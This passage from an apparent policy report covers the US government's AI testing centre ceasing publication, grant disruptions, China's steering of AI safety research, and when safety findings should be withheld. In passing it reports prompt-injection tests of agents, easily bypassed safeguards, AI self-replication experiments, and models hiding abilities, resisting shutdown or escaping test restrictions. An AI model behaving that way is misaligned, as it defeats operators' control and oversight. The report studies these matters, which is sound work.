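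Technical researchers could still lose their grants because of where they worked. In May 2025 NSF cancelled most of its grants to Harvard during the administration's dispute with the university, officially over antisemitism. In July it suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), for similar reasons, including one held by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. Judge Lin ordered NSF in August to restore the UCLA grants. In September another judge found the Harvard cancellations illegal, and the government appealed.

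Both generative AI projects in NSF's first round of safety grants were at these universities, one of them shared with the University of Illinois. NSF's award records would show whether either project lost money. If either did, the cause was a dispute with the university, not the research topic.

New grant terms create a similar risk. Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* (2026) explains that some agencies now require universities to certify that they do not run prohibited diversity programmes, and that some certifications cover the whole institution. A false certification can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. An alignment researcher could therefore be affected by a scholarship in another department. NSF also lost more than 500 workers in 2025, which may slow decisions on all AI proposals.

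Researchers could measure some of these effects by comparing new NSF awards on fairness, robustness and an unrelated part of computer science before and after April 2025, much as Furman and colleagues did for stem-cell research. NSF publishes a summary of every award, and volunteers at Grant Witness list cancelled grants. Researchers would have to read the summaries, because a search for "AI safety" would miss the same experiments described as "AI assurance". From late 2026 they would also need to search for "super intelligence".

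Award data can't show which projects researchers chose not to propose. AI researchers may have censored themselves less than the NIH grant holders in Kempner's survey, since most technical safety work is less controversial than research on sex and drug use, and private funders also support it. A similar survey could ask AI researchers what they left out of their applications, and would need to include people who had stopped applying to federal agencies.

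## Why did the US government's AI testing centre stop publishing?

CAISI appears to have published its last evaluation of a named AI model in spring 2026. Anonymous sources told reporters that White House officials instructed the centre in June to stop publishing reports while they set up a new system for reviewing models. The government has never publicly confirmed or explained that instruction, and it has kept the rules of the new system secret.

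### What CAISI used to publish

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a report on a Chinese model, is a good example of CAISI's public work. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need the company's help to test one. Jinju Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, writes that CAISI ran the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in five areas. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science.

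CAISI combined the results into one measure of ability and compared it with the scores of the best American models over time. DeepSeek's model was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was about eight months behind, performing about as well as the best American models had in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Officials who restrict chip sales to China want to know the size of this gap. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, but other laboratories could download the model and check the result.

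NIST's earlier 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security and censorship as well as performance and cost. In one test, the evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read, such as an email, and checked whether the agent followed them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. The finding was useful to anyone building software on DeepSeek, and it also suited the administration, which wanted other countries to buy American AI.

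In late 2024, under President Biden, the US centre and Britain's AISI jointly reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the centre was renamed CAISI in 2025, it published much less about American models, and its full public evaluations dealt mainly with Chinese ones. By May 2026, before anyone told it to stop publishing, it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published only a few of them.

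### A new mission and two short-lived directors

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to work with industry, test for security risks, assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. A year later, national security was the reported reason for restricting what the centre could publish.

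In April 2026 the centre got a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, who left within days. The White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, which *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) traces to February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Associated Press also reported that the director left within days, but only unnamed officials have linked his departure to the feud.

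Around the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this account to an unnamed Commerce Department official quoted by the news site The Information. If this account is right, the White House was helping to run the centre about two months before the reports stopped.

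On 5 May, under its next director, Chris Fall, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these were earlier partnerships renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and bring in experts from other agencies.

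White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. Trade publications had already reported the agreements, and the announcement contained nothing that would help an attacker. Its removal looks more like the result of a dispute over who should speak for the government on AI testing than an attempt to keep dangerous information secret.

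### Executive Order 14409 and the reported instruction

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. According to Klare, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily submit such models for government review before release, so that they can fix any flaws the reviewers find. The order also calls for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. According to *New AI Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, the order also directs the Justice Department to treat AI-enabled hacking as a priority.

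The NSA, an intelligence agency, controls which models enter the review. It publishes little of what it learns, whereas CAISI belongs to NIST, a civilian institute that regularly publishes measurements and standards. The Journal reported that a presidential memorandum issued the same week gave security officials responsibilities for threats to AI systems, in a section that left out CAISI.

About a week after the order, the Journal's sources said that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government. Some officials told the newspaper that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order set up a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied on the record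 that the entire administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She did not address the instruction in the printed reply.

Critics suspect that the White House wants to spare technology companies bad publicity, but at the time OpenAI was lobbying the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. That is some evidence against the critics' explanation, although a company can value a government tester and still prefer that the results stay private.

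The evidence that CAISI stopped publishing is stronger than the evidence for why. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research. Nobody has released the June instruction, so outsiders don't know exactly what it covered or when it was supposed to end. Officials reportedly meant it to last while they implemented the order. They finished the review framework by 1 August, but the reports did not resume.

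### A seven-page framework that few people may read

The White House would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Three unnamed sources told the news site Axios that there were no plans to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also reports that officials went through the framework with industry representatives on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the officials largely left out open-source developers. A start-up that hasn't seen the criteria can't prepare for a review as well as a large company that has. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the government to publish the document.

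The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that officials are choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get access, without any authority from Congress. The White House describes the framework as voluntary. Outsiders would need to see the terms to judge whether a company can really refuse.

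On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold everything it had found, 30 records with a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small website, summarises the government's letter and its index of the documents:

- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
- Another seven pages are a draft of the June order from 24 May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority.
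- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

The government has an understandable reason to hide the partners' names. Officials said the names came from confidential customer lists, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also show thieves where to look for it. The reason for keeping all seven pages of the framework secret is less clear. The government claimed the national security exemption, which applies only to classified information. But a White House spokesperson had earlier defended the secrecy by saying the administration would not share material with everyone just because it was unclassified,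 according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Both statements could be true if only part of the material is classified, or if officials classified it later. However, the government also claimed it could not separate out any part for release. A judge can read the pages privately to check such claims, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

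The secrecy also affects foreign testers. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a licensing system in practice and asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without a prior British test, and nobody outside the process could check whether the framework was the reason.

### Closer to the White House

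In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. A few days earlier, an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a role in it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that these appointments treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and push aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

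On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, an unnamed White House official blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, also unnamed, told the Associated Press about informal reporting to a White House office. The two accounts come from different people and differ slightly on the arrangements, but both suggest that the White House was taking closer control. Neither contains evidence that anyone has altered a test result.

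CAISI is also poorly placed to resist such pressure. Its director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre too. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to argue over a report than a permanent director would.

Meanwhile, the administration is relying more on companies to check themselves. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, as summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, includes no promise to publish the auditors' findings.

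### Has CAISI started publishing again?

CAISI has published advice since June, but apparently no new test results. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten recommended practices, written with CAISI's help, for companies whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that get around its operator's controls. Actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking do not count.

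The agencies advise companies to give agents as little access as possible, prepare ways to stop them quickly, and assume that the agents will often find weaknesses in their restrictions. This advice is useful to a company that trains agents, but it doesn't help customers or researchers find out which models break out of their restrictions most often, as an evaluation would.

NIST also continues to do public work on testing. In July it launched a separate programme that uses its own unpublished data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme could eventually fill part of the gap, but it does not replace CAISI's security tests on unreleased models.

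### Does the silence make anyone safer?

Officials have good reasons to keep some results secret. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model tested without its safeguards to learn which system is best at breaking into a network and how to get it to help. Foreign governments could learn what American testers can detect. Test questions also have to stay hidden from developers. Companies submit their models voluntarily and might stop if the centre published findings that embarrassed them.

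These reasons apply much less to a report like the one on DeepSeek. Anyone can download that model and test it, and its developer presumably knows its abilities better than CAISI does. Even for an American model, the centre could publish an overall result without the prompts, or wait until the company had fixed a flaw. The reported instruction covered all public assessments of models, without any of these distinctions.

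Without the government's results, the public has to rely on the companies. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about the safety of AI systems depend entirely on tests by their developers or by evaluators the developers choose. The Associated Press contrasts this with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests before sharing the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect because a crash report doesn't help anyone misuse the car. But a hospital choosing an AI system can't run such tests itself, just as a family choosing a car can't.

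Publication also helps testers find their own mistakes, which matters because there is no settled way to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier tests checked only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. If CAISI's methods have a similar flaw, outside scientists can't point it out unless they can see the methods. In June the government restricted two Anthropic models based on its own evaluation, which outsiders have never been able to check.

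Security is therefore a good reason to withhold parts of some reports and delay others, but a weak reason to stop publishing all of them for six months. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials wanted to control AI testing. That explains the breadth of the halt better, and would also explain why the May announcement was removed. But this explanation relies on people who were unhappy with Cairncross, and no official has publicly defended the decision in enough detail to compare the two explanations.

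### What Britain publishes and withholds

Britain's AISI kept publishing while CAISI published nothing. In August and September 2026, AISI released results on actions AI models took that nobody had asked for or approved. It tests models from the same American companies and works with British intelligence agencies, so it has to handle many of the same secrets.

Since 2024, AISI's policy has been to publish only a selection of its results and to leave out material that is commercially sensitive or could harm national security. It keeps details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare their models for the tests. It has sometimes withheld the names of models too. In May 2024 it published results showing that the safeguards of five models from major companies were easy to bypass with prompts, but it identified each model only by a colour and didn't say which company had made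 it.

Under this approach, AISI decides what to release, and outsiders can't tell what is missing. A minister could also stop the reports, because AISI is part of a government department and no law requires it to publish. AISI might lose access to models if companies disliked the results it published, though nobody has shown that its publications contributed to its exclusion from the Mythos 5.1 tests. Still, the British reports show that a government can publish some findings about frontier models without disclosing everything it knows.

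### Would more money or a new law help?

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. If a safety researcher at a leading company costs roughly $1 million a year in pay and computing, CAISI's whole budget would cover ten. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because the people it needs can earn far more in industry.

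He was answering Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee had approved the bill unanimously in June. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

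More money would let CAISI test more models, but it would not by itself bring back the reports. The centre published its DeepSeek evaluations on the same $10 million, and by all accounts it stopped because officials told it to. A permanent place in law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect publication only if Congress also required the centre to publish and said what it could leave out. If the law merely allowed CAISI to publish, the White House could again tell it to stop. The discussion FedScoop describes was about money and staff, not a duty to publish.

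Congress could, for example, require the centre to publish an unclassified summary of every evaluation within 90 days of a model's release, and to report confidentially to congressional committees on anything it withheld. Such a rule would keep dangerous details secret but force officials to justify each omission to someone outside the White House. The Corson panel proposed a similar compromise in 1982. If both chambers don't pass H.R. 9363 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and could add such a rule then.

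## How does China direct its AI safety research?

China's leaders direct AI safety research mainly by telling funders, standards bodies and state laboratories what the country needs. They also have wide legal powers over secrets and travel. Chinese scientists still publish regularly on how advanced models could deceive people or escape control. The clearest limit on their work is on political content, which Chinese officials also treat as a safety problem.

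### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese title of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the main official document on the subject, and in the full name of TC260, the national "cybersecurity" standards committee that wrote it. Jeffrey Ding translates the word as "safety/security" in *ChinAI #343*, an issue of his newsletter of translations from Chinese.

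A Western safety researcher would recognise much of TC260's framework, which describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test environment into real systems. But it also counts foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as a safety risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, adds that the framework covers threats to the state's ideology and "cognitive warfare".

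China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put a political risk first in a list of six AI risks he published in September 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* summarises the list. Chen warned that hostile forces would use deepfakes and AI-generated text to spread political rumours. Cyberattacks came second, and none of the six headings was about AI escaping human control.

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), worries about loss of control. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, CAC official Wang Lihong named this risk at a press conference that month, but also complained that some countries publish misleading test reports on AI models to discredit their rivals. This complaint presumably covers CAISI's critical evaluations of DeepSeek. The Chinese and US governments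 therefore both see a security interest in evaluations of Chinese models, for opposite reasons.

Since 2023 public chatbots in China have had to uphold "core socialist values". Under technical requirements that TC260 issued in 2024, a company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the state. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Engineers can use the same training method to make a model refuse questions about nerve gas and about the Tiananmen massacre, so a paper on "content safety" may help with both.

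The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 study which found that political requirements are increasingly part of the technical standards for generative AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on what foreign visitors heard at China's main AI conference that summer, concludes that regulators still care mainly about content, not about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

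### From party documents to grant applications

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of basic research. Its yearly notice to applicants, *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2026), begins with Xi Jinping's instructions on basic research and the goal of making China a leading scientific power by 2035. The notice says the foundation works under the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023.

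Officials turn such goals into guides for particular programmes, universities circulate the guides, and scientists write proposals to fit them. Through its general programme, the foundation also funds topics that scientists choose themselves.

The programme closest to AI safety is the National Natural Science Foundation of China's major research plan on explainable and general AI. Its guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), starts from three weaknesses of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models: it fails easily under unfamiliar conditions, its decisions are hard to explain, and it needs too much data. The foundation wants a theory of why deep learning works, methods that combine learning with explicit rules, and applications in science.

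The Chinese guide makes robustness and interpretability priorities as a route to better AI and to a leading position in international competition. The American AI Action Plan also made them priorities, mainly so that the armed forces could rely on AI. A scientist who studies how a network reaches its decisions could easily apply under the Chinese guide, but one who studies whether a model hides its abilities from testers would probably have to describe the work as interpretability.

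The government also runs a national "major project" on AI, which has much more ambitious aims. The project office's first open call of 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, sets six tasks to be finished in two years. The first is to build AI agents that form scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The agents have to run safely, but the task is not safety research. The project's overall goal is for China to lead the world in AI, which includes having fairly complete laws and ethical rules for it.

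TC260's framework provides no funding and isn't law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can use it to judge companies (reprinted by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). It can still affect research, because companies that expect officials to judge them by it will want tests and safeguards that match. TC260 calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks in the same paragraph that makes innovation "the first priority".

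Scientists at state laboratories help write these priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new group on AI safety standards. His deputies come from the national cyber emergency centre, a think tank of the industry ministry, a police research institute and a centre that tests information security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. Days later TC260 listed the safety of AI agents among its priorities for the year, but companies were also releasing agents quickly, which gave it another reason to do so.

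### Who may take part

China has no direct equivalent of Britain's AISI, but universities, state think tanks and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. The association mainly represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that the association held the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

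Chinese scientists can study AI safety without belonging to the association, whose future is uncertain. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body proposed by China, to replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260's framework names the organization as a platform for international cooperation.

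Ethics review gives officials a more direct say. Under rules that ten government departments issued in 2023, an institution whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee of at least seven people. Some projects then need a second review by experts whom the authorities choose, including projects on AI systems that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions where people's safety or health is at risk. A team that wanted to measure how well a model changes people's political views might therefore need two approvals. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers further AI-specific ethics-review regulations in 2026. It is unclear how strictly committees apply such rules to safety experiments.

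Limits on travel are more intrusive. People whose jobs involve state secrets and senior staff of state companies have long needed permission to go abroad. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials now also required this of some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer, according to the version in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to a report in Business Standard, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*.

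Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions. It is unclear how many people need permission, how often officials refuse it, or whether any of those affected work on safety.

China has also published rules on exit bans, which took effect on 15 September 2026. The rules allow officials to stop people from leaving the country if those people endanger its "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). That phrase could cover a great deal of AI research.

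Travel limits may slow safety research more than they appear to. Researchers who can't travel can still post papers online, but the Corson panel found in 1982 that people learn practical know-how mostly by working beside those who have it. American visa refusals also restrict this contact.

### What the law allows and what researchers publish

Chinese officials can classify scientific information under the State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in 2024. Rules from 2015 let them do so if disclosure would reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology. This is a much broader reason than the American one, which requires likely damage to national security. The 2015 rules exclude anything already public in China or abroad. The revised law also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have adverse effects if released. A scientist at a state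 institution could find it hard to predict what counts as a work secret.

Since 2021, a more specific rule has barred researchers from publishing the details of a software flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, unless officials agree, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. A Chinese team that used an AI model to find new flaws would have to follow this rule, even if it was studying the model rather than the flaws.

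There is no known case of officials using secrecy law to stop an AI safety paper in China, though such a case would be unlikely to become public. Safety papers do appear regularly. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024. It identified 11 research groups that had written a large share of them. The papers' subjects included removing dangerous knowledge from models, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". The count is more than two years old and depends on what Concordia AI regards as frontier safety, so it gives only a rough idea of the field's size.

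In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI agents built on two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves, in five out of ten trials with Meta's model and nine out of ten with Alibaba's. The team had told the agents to copy themselves, so the experiment measured whether they could, not whether they would without being asked. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists later Chinese work that measures the risk of self-replication.

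Chinese organisations also publish unfavourable test results. A state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to issue #24 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring programme, reported in the newsletter in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold.

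Chinese companies also help safety researchers elsewhere by releasing the weights of their best models. China introduced new AI export controls in October 2026, but Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end these releases.

### Does central direction make the field move quickly?

The best evidence for speed is the framework, which TC260 has rewritten every year since 2024. The 2025 version added a principle on preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. The 2026 version has separate sections on AI agents and robots. It also describes models breaking into outside systems during tests, incidents that American companies had disclosed only that summer.

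But a government can write about a danger much faster than it can get scientists to study it. Myers found that changing topic was expensive for biomedical researchers, and Chinese scientists would also have to replace expertise and equipment. The papers Concordia AI counted came out before the first version of the framework, so the framework can't have prompted them. Earlier official statements on AI may have helped, and Chinese scientists may also have been influenced by the foreign papers that scientists everywhere read.

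China's leaders also encouraged local governments to use AI sooner in critical infrastructure after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held its first session on AI since 2018 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*). Legal scholars have drafted at least three model AI laws, but these are only proposals. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new duties.

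Companies have been slower to act on safety than the official documents suggest. The Asia Society's visitors found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of its own. Some people they met blamed American limits on chip exports, which leave laboratories with less computing power for tests. They may be right, but companies that want the chips also have an interest in making this argument.

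Central direction has quickly changed China's official priorities. Its effect on the research itself is much less certain, because nobody has compared Chinese safety papers from before and after each framework with papers in a field the frameworks did not cover.

### Are some questions off limits?

Chinese scientists can study deception, self-replication and loss of control in AI, and regulators now name these dangers too. The party has done nothing to AI safety research comparable to its abolition of sociology in 1952. But not all officials rank these dangers highly. The think tank that tested coding models gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Such a ranking could make this research harder to fund, even though it is permitted.

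The NSFC also offers funding for ideas that experts strongly disagree about. In *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026), its information science department asked for "non-consensus" projects that would struggle to pass ordinary review. Each can receive 1 million to 10 million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $1.4 million), normally for up to five years. A disputed theory of alignment might qualify. But the projects must still serve the country's official aims for science, and challenging the party is much riskier than challenging other scientists.

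Questions about the state's own use of AI are the most likely to be off limits. A Chinese scientist could test whether training a model to flatter its users makes it less truthful, but testing whether political censorship does the same would be much riskier, because the result could be read as an attack on the censorship rules. Studying how officials might use AI to monitor critics would be risky for the same reason. Researchers outside China can test DeepSeek's models for censorship, as CAISI did in 2025.

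Counting papers by topic could show whether Chinese scientists publish less than others on these subjects, but not why. Some may have no interest in them, and others may have dropped an idea before writing anything down, as some American scientists told Kempner they had. A survey like hers would be difficult in China because the scientists with the most to report would have good reason not to answer.

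## Which AI safety findings should be withheld from publication?

American and Chinese officials have restricted whole subjects and series of reports, often with little regard for how much harm a particular finding could do. Some findings do call for secrecy. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce working instructions. But most safety research contains nothing so dangerous, and withholding it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether an AI system is safe.

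### What a paper gives away

Criminals and rival states can read published papers too, so one way to sort safety findings is by what they would gain from them. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about joint research between countries such as the United States and China. They considered whether it would make AI more capable, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. Publication can carry the first two risks even when nobody is cooperating.

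Evaluations of dangerous abilities can reveal the most sensitive information. To test whether a model could help make a weapon, testers have to write questions about the difficult steps, along with an answer key. An attacker would learn little from the model's overall score, but could use the questions, the key and the model's best answers as a study guide. Cyber evaluations can be sensitive too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of it.

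Reports of weaknesses in safeguards can give an attacker a ready-made prompt, but the developer needs the same prompt to repair the model.

Some safety methods also make models more capable, as training with human feedback did. Any company or government that builds models can adopt such a method once it is published, though a petty criminal would have no use for it. Whether publication is harmful therefore depends on whether faster progress in AI is itself dangerous, which is a much larger dispute.

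Many other findings, such as a common definition of an "AI incident", have little value to anybody who wants to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could share work on safety procedures and verification more easily than they could share evaluations or research infrastructure. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Verification can still reveal secrets, since an inspector in a data centre might learn how its security works.

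Researchers can publish the harmless parts of a study and withhold the dangerous ones. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how people can plant posts online so that AI search tools cite them. The researchers published their measurements but withheld the templates they had used to generate the posts. They thought defenders needed the measurements to judge how serious the problem was, while manipulators could already buy the practical know-how.

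### When publication helps defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, but at first withheld the weights of the larger versions in case people used them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and learn to detect it. The team gave the larger version's weights only to researchers who asked, then released them to everyone several months later.

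The people who published these models borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely disclose software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that these arguments could be applied directly to AI. They proposed a framework for comparing how much a publication helps those who want to cause harm with how much it helps those who want to prevent it.

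Under the framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. It also depends on whether they could understand the publication and how much else they would need to use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Releasing code also helps less skilled attackers, and releasing a model's weights helps those who can't afford to train one.

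Defenders may also already have the knowledge, or be unable to use it. How much publication helps them depends too on how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can reach everybody who needs it.

Publishing a flaw in a web browser tends to help defenders, provided the researcher first gives the browser's maker time to prepare a patch. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, because software contains many flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

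At the other end is a paper on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, when countries such as India and Pakistan did not yet have nuclear weapons. A centrifuge design would have brought either country closer to a bomb, but it would not have helped the other build a better bunker. No adequate defence existed, and the small protections available did not depend on knowing how to enrich uranium. (A country with its own bomb may deter an attack, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge, but it still can't stop one.)

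They expected AI research to be closer to the enrichment case than software flaws are, because AI can exploit ordinary human habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detection has limits too. When the Grover team ran the model's fake articles through a detector and discarded the ones it caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker with access to a public detector could do the same.

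Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases". They left out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their conclusion is not a complete case for secrecy. GPT-2 also provides little support for secrecy. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, although we can infer little from this about far more capable models.

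They also rejected the common argument that a researcher may as well publish because somebody else soon will. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. They thought researchers should instead choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. They also thought researchers should judge a line of research by what it may lead to, because later work often removes the limitations that make an early result look harmless.

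Under the framework, whether to withhold a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards depends on the model. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter for every user at once, so a short delay before publication makes sense. A developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but attackers can often retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, so the prompt may add little to what they can already do. The hardest case is a weakness that affects many companies' models and has no known fix, because a delay of a few weeks would not be long enough to find one.

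### Open publication by default

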